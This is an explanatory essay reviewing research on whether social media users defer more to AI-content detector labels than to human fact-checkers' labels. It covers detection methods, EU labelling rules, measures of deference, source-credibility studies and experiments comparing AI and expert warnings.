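# Whether people defer more to AI-content detectors than to human fact-checkers

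## How detectors and fact-checkers label content, and how deference is measured

AI-content detectors are programs that estimate whether AI made a text, image, recording or video. Fact-checkers are people, mostly journalists, who investigate whether a claim is true. Social media users see the verdicts of both as short labels on posts, and researchers have tested whether these labels influence users more when they come from software or from people. In this literature, deference means moving one's own judgment towards a source's verdict. This differs from telling a pollster that one trusts the source, and people who report more trust may not defer more.

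Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users AI-made pictures they had found through the fact-checking team of the German press agency dpa. One picture, which had circulated on social media, showed the boxer Mike Tyson in the ring holding a Palestinian flag, a scene that never happened. Some participants saw no labels. Others saw "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on a random half of the AI-made pictures. Neither label said who had made the judgment.

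Suppose one viewer sees a notice that detection software has flagged the Tyson picture as AI-generated, and another sees a notice that professional fact-checkers have examined it and found it fake. Which viewer is less inclined to believe that Tyson held the flag depends partly on what each thinks the notice is based on, and to a surprising degree on how the researcher asks.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

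A typical detector is a classifier, a program that developers train to tell AI-made items from human-made ones using many examples of each. It relies on statistical regularities picked up in training, such as faint patterns in an image's pixel noise or how predictable each next word of a text is, rather than on rules written by its developers. Given a new item, the program returns a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

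Someone has to choose the threshold score above which a detector flags an item as AI-made. A picture that scores 0.83 gets a flag at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more AI-made items but also produces more false positives (human-made items that the detector flags). A score of 0.83 doesn't necessarily mean an 83% chance that AI made the picture, because that chance depends on how the developers calibrated the score and how common AI-made items are among those people submit. Viewers who see only the flag don't see the score, the threshold, or the information they would need to interpret them.

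The technical name for this kind of estimate is forensic detection. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the voluntary rulebook that accompanies the EU's labelling law, defines it as detection that needs no prior marking of the content. Three other methods produce labels with much the same wording without guessing from how the item looks or reads.

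Some detectors look for a particular watermark, an imperceptible signal that an AI company's own tool embeds in the pixels, sound or choice of words. Google's version is SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on transparency across platforms. Finding a watermark is good evidence that AI was used to make or edit an item, but not finding one is weak evidence that it wasn't, because the item may come from a generator that doesn't use that watermark, or editing may have damaged it.

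Provenance data are a signed record, carried in the file, of which tool made it and what happened to it afterwards, usually in the format of an industry coalition called C2PA. LeeYouk (2026) points out in *Unspectacular Feed* that such a record can support a judgment about where a file came from without establishing that its content is accurate, and that a screenshot does not preserve the record. Finally, some labels rely on the creator's own disclosure. The uploader ticks a box, so the label's accuracy depends on the uploader's honesty.

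These methods deserve quite different amounts of deference. In June 2026 Bontcheva and colleagues judged forensic detection not yet mature enough to meet the legal quality standard, made it optional, and allowed companies to restrict its results to verified experts. They also require detection tools to indicate, where technically feasible, whether a result rests on metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or another method. The requirement applies to the tools, so a two-word label in a feed may still omit the method, and a viewer then can't tell a near-certain watermark match from a classifier score that barely passed the threshold.

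### How a fact-checker reaches a verdict

A fact-checker starts from a claim, which for the Tyson picture is that he held that flag in that ring. To test it, a checker would look for the broadcast of the fight and agency photographs of the same moment, search for the earliest copy of the image, and perhaps ask the organisers. The checker then publishes a verdict with the evidence, and a platform that works with fact-checkers can attach a short label linking to the article. This can take hours or days, so professional checks reach only a small share of posts.

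A fact-checker can use evidence to settle a claim even when nobody knows how the accompanying picture was made, so the detector's and fact-checker's verdicts can differ without either being wrong. A genuine photograph with a false caption should pass a perfect detector but fail a fact-check. An AI-made illustration of a real event should be flagged by the detector, even though the fact-checker would rate the claim true.

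In practice, human and automated verdicts also mix. Fact-checkers use detection software among other tools, and the Code requires companies to give them free access to their detection tools, with unlimited requests (access to the less reliable tools that read text watermarks can involve an identity check). A "checked by fact-checkers" label can therefore rest partly on a program's output, and an "AI" label can rest entirely on a person ticking a box. Experiments that vary only the name on the label measure how people respond to that name.

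### Where users meet these verdicts

The law now pushes companies to label AI content, but not to use forensic detectors. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that build generative systems, to mark their output in a machine-readable form. It requires deployers, the organisations and professionals who use these systems, to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted the end of this grace period that day.

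Someone who makes a deepfake privately, for no regular economic gain, falls outside the Act even if they post it on social media. According to the law firm Reed Smith's reading of the final guidelines that the Commission published in July 2026, a platform also does not become a deployer by hosting or labelling other people's AI content. Visible labels on much of what people see in their feeds therefore depend on platform policy.

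Companies can sign the Code as a ready-made way to comply. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard visual label is an icon built around the letters "AI". Its stated purpose is to inform viewers about the content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, but viewers may interpret it differently.

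Facebook, Instagram and Threads use the label "AI info". Meta's *Labeling AI Content* says the company began labelling posts in May 2024 if it found industry-standard signals in them or their uploaders disclosed that AI had made them. By that description, the label relies on signals and disclosure rather than a classifier's estimate. Even an editing tool that uses AI to change a photo's size or colour may leave such a signal, as Meta explains on a help page. Later in 2024, the company moved the label for merely edited content into the post's menu but kept it in plain view for generated content, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Most recently, Bell (2026), in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*, reported on 2 December that creators who don't disclose AI use will lose reach on Facebook and Instagram,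 which presumably requires Meta to have another way of detecting undisclosed use.

YouTube also asks uploaders to disclose realistic AI content, and it labels the output of its own AI tools. In 2026 it began to label some photorealistic AI content that uploaders had not disclosed, according to a marketing blog (Satish M, 2026, *AI Labels Everywhere*). In October it extended labelling to AI-generated music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*). The automatic labels on undisclosed content are the closest example here to a detector label in the strict sense if a classifier produces them, but they may also come from watermarks and metadata.

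Platforms label AI content inconsistently, so users can infer very little from a missing label. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded test items carrying standard provenance signals and found that only 61% received a label. Platforms had labeled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the audit's sample.

People can also check content themselves. The Code requires its signatories to offer a detection tool, generally free and open to the public where the public may see the content, but each company's tool need only recognise that company's own output. TikTok's public checker, launched in November 2026, covers only content from TikTok's and ByteDance's own apps (Chen, 2026, *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*). Meta has a research demo that checks whether an image came from Meta AI (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta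 is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Commercial detectors such as GPTZero, familiar from disputes over student essays, guess from the content itself whether any company's AI produced it.

Others ask a chatbot whether a post is real. The reply may draw on web pages, a watermark reader or only the model's own assessment of the picture, and it sounds equally confident in each case. Chatbots are software but do something close to a fact-checker's job, so they don't fit neatly into the category of detector or fact-checker.

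The remaining kind of label is the crowd note. On X, users write Community Notes under misleading posts, and a note becomes visible once enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025 when it ended its fact-checking partnerships there. Because platforms use crowd notes, experiments on label source often include a crowd label alongside labels from software and professionals.

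### Four measures of deference

The simplest measure is stated trust. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, showed 1,003 US adults an example of a fact-check label and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how effective such labels are and how confident they felt in them, for each of four sources. Labels from professional fact-checkers averaged 4.24, news media 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. The gap between fact-checkers and algorithms is statistically reliable but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Respondents rated the labels in the abstract, so the ratings don't measure whether a label would change their minds about a post.

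Belief in the item is a closer measure of deference. Researchers show the same post with different labels to different groups and compare how far each group believes it. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event in each picture had happened, and found that the labels lowered belief in the AI-made pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. Seeing labels on some posts also slightly raised belief in posts without one, by roughly a fifth as much. It is therefore worth including a separate group that sees no labels, because comparing labelled with unlabelled posts in one feed would overstate the label's effect.

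Belief is still an indirect measure of deference to a detector, because a viewer can fully accept that AI made the Tyson picture and continue to believe that he held up a flag that night.

Many studies measure people's intention to share content, because platforms worry about spread. But people also share things to amuse their friends, signal a loyalty or mock what they are sharing. LeeYouk summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels describing how content was made reduced belief in misleading posts, while labels giving only the AI origin had little effect on intentions to engage with them. The second result alone might suggest that viewers had ignored the label.

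Weight of advice, the fourth measure, comes from research on how people use advisers. A participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a viewer estimates a 40% chance that AI made a picture. A detector puts the chance at 80%, and the viewer revises their estimate to 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, which means the viewer moved halfway to the detector's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change the viewer's estimate, and 1 means the viewer adopted the detector's estimate.

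The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and it can produce extreme values when the two are close. For example, a viewer who starts at 78, hears 80 and settles on 84 scores 3. The score is negative when someone moves away from the advice. Researchers usually cap or drop such cases, and their choice can shift the average. An average of 0.5 can also mean that half the participants adopted the advice fully and half ignored it. The larger limitation for this subject is that the formula needs a first answer and a piece of advice on the same numerical scale. A detector's percentage fits easily, but a label reading "False" has to be turned into a number first, and most experiments on fact-check labels don't record a first answer.

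Studies can therefore rank the sources differently. In a survey that presents four labellers side by side, people can compare them and may report a preference that has no effect when they see a single label under a post. A study that measures sharing can find no difference between two sources because neither affected people's reasons for sharing.

Even belief and weight of advice can rank the two sources differently for the same person. The viewer in the earlier example started at 40 and moved to 60 after seeing a detector's score of 80. If fact-checkers had instead said flatly that AI made the picture, which a researcher would code as 100, and the viewer had moved to 64, the viewer would have ended up more convinced. But the fact-checkers' weight of advice would have been only 24/60, or 0.4, against the detector's 0.5, because the viewer would have closed a smaller share of a larger gap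 between the starting belief and the advice.

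## What source-credibility research predicts for labels from software, experts and crowds

Source credibility is how competent and honest an audience believes a source to be. Long before platforms had labels, psychologists studied its effect by attributing the same message to different sources and measuring how far opinions moved. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment, and label studies still use its basic design.

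Hovland and Weiss gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publisher, which they varied between booklets while keeping the text the same. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy five days earlier. Others read the same article attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students gave their own opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

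Immediately after reading, the share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position exceeded the share in which they moved away by 23.0 percentage points for trusted sources and 6.6 points for distrusted ones. Students learned about as many facts from both kinds of source, so they had evidently read the distrusted articles and discounted them. Most of the gap came from two of the topics. It was 36 points on submarines, while on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, so the figures for single topics rest on about 30 students per source.

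Four weeks later the gap had gone, with the trusted sources' net effect down to about 12% and the distrusted sources' up to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurred because the students still remembered some of the argument but no longer spontaneously connected it with the author who had made them doubt it. They expected the difference to return if someone reminded the students who had written what.

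A label reminds people while they are looking at the post. Someone who thinks of the Tyson picture a month later has to rely on memory, and may have forgotten the label itself as well as who applied it. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, 612 people rated a set of claims, saw corrections of the false ones, and rated them again immediately and after a month. How well they remembered which claims were false explained 66% of the variation in how far their old beliefs returned. If people forget that the picture was labelled fake, it can hardly matter by then whether software or a journalist labelled it.

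In Hovland and Weiss's study, Oppenheimer and Pravda were 92 percentage points apart in trust, and such contrasts moved net opinion by 16 points across all four topics. Jia and Lee's respondents rated fact-checkers' labels only slightly above algorithms' labels. If influence roughly follows trust, the difference between the effects of a software label and a fact-checker label should be much smaller than anything Hovland and Weiss saw. Hovland and Weiss also had no version of the articles without a named source, so they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or Pravda's made it less so, though they leaned towards the second explanation. If the same is true of labels, the source would matter mainly to people who actively distrust one of the sources, and most others would treat the labels alike.

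### Expertise and trustworthiness

Credibility combines expertise, the ability to get the answer right, with trustworthiness, the willingness to report it honestly. A viewer might think that a detector has no reason to lie but is often wrong, and that fact-checkers are usually right but have a reason to lie. Which label sways that viewer more will depend on whether the viewer gives more weight to expertise or to trustworthiness.

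Guillory and Geraci (2013), in *Correcting erroneous inferences in memory*, tried to separate the effects of a source's trustworthiness and expertise. Their participants read that someone had seen a politician take a bribe, and then read a retraction. People often go on reasoning from a false report after a retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Among sources with similar expertise, retractions from the more trustworthy ones reduced this effect more, but expertise made no difference among sources that were similarly trustworthy.

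Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, repeated the test with 53 Australian students and six invented news stories. In one of them, a mining company had supposedly poisoned a river, and a named person then denied it. Ecker and Antonio varied who this person was (a water department biologist and a mine employee were among the candidates) and scored from 0 to 10 how far the students still reasoned as if the company were guilty:

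| Source of the retraction | Continued reliance on the false report |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.31 |
| Low expertise, low trustworthiness | 5.04 |
| High expertise, low trustworthiness | 5.19 |
| Low expertise, high trustworthiness | 4.37 |
| High expertise, high trustworthiness | 4.33 |

Trustworthiness lowered the score by about three quarters of a point, while expertise had no measurable effect. A second experiment, with 68 students, did not reproduce the trustworthiness effect, and retractions failed in it no matter who made them. Ecker and Antonio suspect that asking the students to rate the credibility of every message as they read made them unusually sceptical. *Vaccination against misinformation*, a later experiment on the same effect, also found trustworthy sources no better than expert ones at reducing it.

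*The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability* (Susmann and Wegener, 2022) gives another reason to doubt that expertise is irrelevant. It points out that Guillory and Geraci's "experts" on the bribe included the politician himself and his campaign manager. Both knew a lot about the matter but had an obvious motive to deny it.

Susmann and Wegener wrote a story about a warehouse fire in which a police investigator denies an early report of carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders. The investigator had either more than 20 years' experience or none, and either owned stock in the warehouse company or had no stake. Among 226 online participants, experience raised belief in a disinterested investigator's denial by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for how honest he seemed. When the investigator owned stock, experience made his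 denial slightly less believable. A second study with 353 students also found that expertise helped only the disinterested investigator, although his reputation for honesty mattered roughly twice as much.

Part of the disagreement may come from the outcome measure. In Susmann and Wegener's study, expertise clearly affected whether participants said they believed the denial, but its effect on their inferences about the fire was weaker and statistically uncertain. Ecker and Antonio mainly measured inferences.

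This work suggests that trust in a label may depend on what stake its source seems to have in the verdict. Software has no career or party, so viewers might give its technical competence full weight. But software has owners, and a viewer who suspects that a platform tunes its detector in its own interest may treat the verdict much as Susmann and Wegener's participants treated the investigator who owned stock. Fact-checkers face the same problem with people who see them as politically motivated.

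The effect of a source's credibility also depends on when people learn who the source is. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) gave 435 people a news report containing a claim and a retraction, each from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. When readers learned the source just before each message, a retraction from a credible source reduced the false claim's influence. Credibility had no detectable effect on their later judgments if they learned the sources only after answering questions about the event. (Hovland and Weiss did find an effect when the source was named at the end, but their students had the whole booklet and could look ahead.) A label that opens with its source should therefore show a larger source effect than an "AI info" tag that gives the basis for the verdict only after a click.

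### Corrections from experts and from ordinary users

In *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, Vraga and Bode (2017) tested whether a correction on social media has to come from an authority to work. They showed students a simulated Twitter feed in which someone shared a news story blaming the Zika outbreak on genetically modified mosquitoes. The correction came from another user, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or from both. A control group saw a feed that didn't mention Zika.

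In *Expert organizations can be effective in correcting health misinformation on social media*, Vraga (2017) reports that one reply from the CDC reduced the false belief compared with the control group, but one user's reply did not. A CDC reply after a user's reply reduced the belief further. A user's reply after the CDC's added nothing, and it seemed to confuse students who had not initially believed the story. Replying did not harm the CDC's credibility.

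The CDC has expertise, a familiar name and considerable public trust, so the experiment can't show which of these made its reply effective. Only one of the two replies beat the control group, but that alone doesn't show how much the replies differed from each other. In a further experiment by Vraga, peers' corrections of a Zika rumour on both Facebook and Twitter worked only if they cited a source, which suggests that users can borrow a source's authority. Community Notes usually link to evidence and have also passed a vote, so these crowd labels are quite different from a lone stranger's reply.

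Walter and colleagues (2020) pooled 24 effects from studies of health corrections on social media, with 6,086 participants. The average effect was d = 0.40, which means the average person who saw a correction held more accurate beliefs than about 66% of those who didn't. The true effect may be smaller, because they could not exclude publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful experiments. Corrections by experts worked better than those by non-experts.

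That result supports fact-checkers over crowds only indirectly, because it compares one set of studies with another. The studies that used experts may also have used different rumours, longer corrections or more attentive participants. Suppose any correction shifts beliefs by 0.5 on a new topic like Zika and by 0.2 on an old one like vaccines, whoever makes it. If eight in ten expert studies but only two in ten user studies concern new topics, the average shift will be 0.44 for experts and 0.26 for users. A meta-analyst would find a sizeable advantage for experts even though the source made no difference in any study.

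The baseline can also vary. Most studies in the pool compared people who saw a correction with people who saw only the misinformation, but three used a control group that saw neither. The same correction will look weaker with such a control group, because it has to undo the harm of the false story before it shows any benefit.

Experiments that vary only the source avoid these problems, because random assignment makes everything else equal on average. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. In their reading, such experiments tend to show that a correction's content matters more than its source. They cite later work by Vraga and Bode in which corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. Vraga and Bode have therefore found an expert body more effective than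 a stranger in one case and about as effective in another.

Altay and colleagues' own experiment is a less direct test. They showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom posts about COVID-19, some with a short user comment saying that the post was false. For a third of the participants, the comment also carried a prominent preview of a news organisation's fact-check. The preview lowered belief by a further 0.05 points on a four-point scale, which was not statistically significant. But the comments alone had very little effect, particularly in the United Kingdom, where few people believed the posts anyway, so it's hard to learn much from this experiment about which sources correct best.

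For *When are Fact-Checks Effective?*, van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 16 European countries. Most participants read an invented article claiming that asylum requests had soared in 2020, and then a fact-check with official figures. The fact-check carried the name of either the national public broadcaster or EuroFacts, an organisation the researchers had made up. Reading it lowered acceptance of the claim by 1.29 points on a five-point scale. It worked about as well under the made-up name as under the broadcaster's, with a difference of 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07).

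This is the strongest evidence here for a small source effect, since the interval rules out all but a tiny average difference. But both sources were professional and presented the same Eurostat evidence, which a short label would lack. Only 64% of participants could later recall which source had published the fact-check, and a source's name can't influence people who overlook it. The average also hides the fact that people with little trust in the public broadcaster responded better to EuroFacts.

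### Extending credibility to machines

None of these experiments had a machine as the source, and ideas like honesty may not apply to one. Sundar (2008), in *The MAIN Model*, offered a way to extend the theory, arguing that people online rarely have time to evaluate information carefully, so they rely on interface cues that bring rules of thumb to mind. An expert's name suggests that authorities are usually right. A count of likes suggests that a view many people share probably has some merit. Signs that a machine made a choice trigger the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective, precise and free of personal bias.

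On this account, labels from fact-checkers, crowds and software may all persuade, but for different reasons. The machine heuristic also has a negative form, the belief that machines are rigid and can't understand context or intention. Someone can hold the positive and negative beliefs at once, so later experimenters have measured them separately. The effect of a software label therefore depends on which belief the situation brings to mind.

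Research on forecasting advice helps fill this gap. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make predictions, such as how well business students had done, based on information from the students' applications. Participants could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Both made mistakes, but participants lost more confidence in the model than in the human after seeing them.

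Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, which measured weight of advice, participants estimated how heavy a stranger was from a photograph. They gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

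The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants relied on a first impression because they didn't learn whether the algorithm had been right, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen it make mistakes. The studies also compared algorithms with different human alternatives. Past participants' guesses about a stranger's weight resemble a crowd label more than a professional fact-check, so this kind of algorithm appreciation is better evidence that people prefer software to crowds than that they prefer it to experts.

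Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks that seem to require measurement and calculation. Describing the same task in more objective terms increased trust in the algorithm.

This finding is particularly important for detector labels. Whether AI made a picture sounds like a technical question that can be answered from the pixels, while whether a post is misleading sounds like a matter of context and judgment. The same viewer might accept software's verdict on the first question and resent it on the second. Most experiments on label source test labels for misleading content, so poor results for software in them would not necessarily apply to detectors.

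### Three predictions for detector labels

Suppose two groups see the Tyson picture with the notice "This picture was made with AI", credited to detection software for one group and to professional fact-checkers for the other. The research so far supports three different predictions about how the groups would respond.

One prediction is that people will defer more to the software, because detection looks like an objective technical task and a program seems to have no stake in the answer. People who see the software's label should then be more certain that AI made the picture than people who see the fact-checkers' label, and this difference should be largest among those who hold the positive machine heuristic. It should also shrink or reverse if both labels read "This picture is misleading". If the difference were the same under both wordings, task objectivity would not explain it, and general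 faith in machines or distrust of fact-checkers would be a better explanation.

People might instead defer less to software, because they think it lacks judgment and trust it less after seeing it make errors. If they doubt its judgment, they should defer more to fact-checkers from the first label onwards, especially on pictures whose meaning depends on context, such as satire. If they are reacting to errors, deference to software might start out equal or higher, and fall below deference to fact-checkers only after the source wrongly flags a genuine photograph. To test this, researchers would have to show the same mistake to people who get labels from software and people who get them from fact-checkers, then measure how far each group follows the next label. An experiment with a single label and no feedback would miss the effect, and could even show a preference for software among people who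 would abandon a detector after a week of using it.

The source may also make no difference on average. Both notices would then change beliefs by about the same amount, compared with no notice. Showing this would take a large study, because any difference is likely to be small and a small study could easily miss it. If the gap in influence were as large as the gap in Jia and Lee's trust ratings, about a sixth of a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 560 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Susmann and Wegener's first study, which looked for larger effects, had fewer than 60 people in each group.

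An average difference of zero between the two labels could arise in two ways. Viewers may respond to the verdict and ignore who gave it, so the two notices should work equally well both among people who trust fact-checkers and among people who don't. Or strong opposing reactions may cancel out, as they partly did for the public broadcasters in van Erkel and colleagues' study. Viewers who distrust fact-checkers would then follow the software more, and viewers who trust them would follow the fact-checkers more. In that case, a platform that switched labels would change who believes the Tyson picture without changing how many people do.

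## The case that people defer more to software

Someone who thinks journalists are biased can dismiss a fact-checker's label on the Tyson picture for that reason. It is harder to accuse a program of bias, and people scrolling through a feed may never think to ask which company owns it.

People who trust fact-checkers may also believe a detector, because they expect a machine to be right about a technical question. If people who distrust fact-checkers believe the detector too, software labels would have more influence on average, even without any special authority, because they would also persuade people who reject human labels.

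Jia and Lee's survey respondents rated fact-checkers' labels slightly above algorithms', which seems to count against the claim that people defer more to software. But people may say they trust one source and then follow another, as participants in a Singapore experiment did.

### One warning, four possible sources

In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) tested the idea directly in May 2023 with 2,049 US adults who regularly used Facebook or Twitter. Each participant scrolled through four true and four false posts, drawn from 16 that fact-checking organisations had recently examined. One of the false posts claimed that Florida's governor had called in the National Guard to block the entrances to Disney World.

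Horne randomly divided the participants into five groups of about 400. One group saw no warnings. The other four saw a warning on every false post, attributed to an AI tool, fact-checkers, other social media users or the platform, depending on the group. Participants rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they would be to share it on five-point scales. Horne coded these from −1 to +1, so one step, such as from "somewhat distrust" to "distrust completely", is 0.5.

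The first two columns of figures show how each warning changed the ratings of false posts compared with no warning, after adjusting for age, education, politics and other traits. The last column covers only people with little trust in news organisations.

| Source named in the warning | Trust | Willingness to share | Fall in trust among people with low trust in news (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
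| AI | −0.160 | −0.068 | 0.471 |
| Fact-checkers | −0.127 | −0.072 | 0.213 |
| Other users | −0.117 | −0.045 | 0.198 |
| Platform | −0.108 | −0.070 | not significant |

Every warning lowered trust. Warnings from AI lowered it by about a third of a step on the answer scale, and warnings from fact-checkers by a quarter of a step. Trust had little room to fall further, because people who saw no warning already somewhat distrusted the average false post.

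AI ranked above fact-checkers, but the gap is too small to be sure of. In a simple comparison it was 0.023, about a twentieth of a step, and not statistically significant (p = 0.17). With the adjustments it was 0.032, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.079, according to the study's *Supplemental Material* (Horne, 2025). The data are therefore consistent with a modest advantage for AI, no difference, or a tiny advantage for fact-checkers. AI's lead over the platform and over other users was also no longer significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons.

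The source of the warning made little difference to participants' willingness to share, and the fact-checkers' warning had a slightly larger coefficient than the AI warning. But participants were reluctant to share false posts even without a warning. Their combined score for the four posts averaged −3.26, on a scale with a minimum of −4.

The clearest result for software came from people with little trust in news organisations. Before the experiment, Horne asked participants whether the news media were capable of doing their job, would never knowingly report something false, and followed sound principles. The low-trust group was everyone whose answers added up to less than zero on a scale from −6 to 6. The median participant scored −1, so this group included at least half of the participants. In this group, the AI warning had more than twice the effect of the fact-checkers' warning and was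 significantly more effective than each of the other three warnings. Among people with more trust in news, the AI warning was no more effective than the others.

In Horne's regressions, this difference comes from the fact-checkers' warning, whose effect shrank as people's trust in news fell, while the effect of the AI warning barely changed. For someone who scores −4 on trust in news, the fitted lines predict that the AI warning lowers combined trust in the four false posts by 0.56 points and the fact-checkers' warning by only 0.22. For someone who scores +4, the predictions are 0.64 and 0.90. So people who distrusted the news discounted the human warnings rather than having unusual faith in AI, as the argument for software predicts.

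The same lines cross just above zero, and Horne's average participant scored about −1.5, so AI's small overall lead depends on how many people in the sample distrusted the news. In a population that was neutral on average, the predicted lead would almost disappear. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024) also reports 21 experiments in which fact-checkers' labels reduced belief even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. According to The Psychologist, the reduction was 12.9% for people with no trust in fact-checkers, compared with nearly 30% overall.

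Some of the reasons Horne's participants gave for their ratings fit the idea that AI seems neutral. "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media", one wrote. People in the AI group used "the AI" more than any other two-word phrase, while people in the other groups tended to write about "the warning" without naming its source. This may partly reflect novelty, as ChatGPT was six months old. But novelty wouldn't explain why the human warnings were less effective among people who distrusted the news.

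People's existing views can affect whether they accept a correction from software, even if the software seems neutral. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which a total of 1,372 people read a false claim that falling gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest violent crime rate in 50 years, then saw an automated fact-checker correct it. In the first study, participants' expectations of the system's accuracy varied widely, and the better the claim suited their views on gun control, the more they went on believing it. In the second, those views mattered less if participants had read that the system was 97% accurate rather than 67%. Neither study included a human fact-checker, so they can't show whether people would have resisted a journalist's correction more. They do suggest that apparent neutrality isn't enough to overcome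 people's views unless they also think the software is competent.

Horne attached warnings only to false posts, so every warning was correct, and people who doubt anything with a label do just as well as people who weigh the label carefully. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) found in three experiments with 1,313 people that readers also rely on misplaced warnings. A larger effect for AI in Horne's experiment could therefore reflect either good judgment about AI or a readiness to follow it whether or not it is right.

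### AI and an expert on the same screen

Each of Horne's participants saw warnings from only one source, so nobody had to choose between AI and fact-checkers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, tested that choice in three experiments with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers judged whether health headlines were true or false and earned a bonus for accuracy. In a pilot study, people working alone were right only 50% to 60% of the time on most headlines, so advice had plenty of room to help.

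With each headline, participants saw the verdicts of three, five or seven earlier participants and of one "expert", marked with a graduation cap. Some also saw an AI model's verdict. In the first experiment, which had 201 people in its main phase, Lu and colleagues told participants that the experts claimed a background in a field such as medicine or nursing. In the second, with 208 people, they described the experts as researchers whose degrees they had verified. The AI was always right in both experiments, though participants didn't know this. The third experiment, with 373 people, again used self-described experts, but with two AI models that were 80% and 55% accurate.

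Lu and colleagues then estimated how much a correct expert, a correct AI verdict and a wrong AI verdict each changed a participant's odds of judging a headline correctly:

| Experiment | Correct expert | Correct AI | Wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described experts, perfect AI | 0.27 | 0.72 | none shown |
| Verified experts, perfect AI | 0.60 | 0.80 | none shown |
| Self-described experts, imperfect AI | 0.31 | 0.60 | −1.02 |

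The weights are log-odds, which are easier to understand as probabilities. In the first experiment, they imply that someone who saw an expert's wrong verdict and no AI verdict had a 48% chance of judging the headline correctly. Making the expert's verdict correct raised this to 55%, while keeping it wrong and adding a correct AI verdict raised it to 65%. The gap was much smaller with verified experts, where the chance rose from 45% to 59% with a correct expert and to 64% with a correct AI.

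In the third experiment, when the AI was wrong and the expert was right, participants had only about a 35% chance of judging correctly, so roughly 65% sided with the AI. When the AI was right and the expert was wrong, 66% sided with the AI. These similar rates fit Lu and colleagues' conclusion that people couldn't tell the AI's mistakes from its correct verdicts. The 80% accurate model still improved participants' judgments overall, but the 55% accurate one didn't.

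The weight of −1.02 may exaggerate the damage from wrong verdicts, because headlines that a language model misjudges may also be harder for people. But when Lu and colleagues compared people with and without AI on the same headlines, wrong verdicts still changed people's accuracy more than correct ones did. The better model's wrong verdicts lowered accuracy by 0.41 standard deviations, and its correct verdicts raised it by 0.23.

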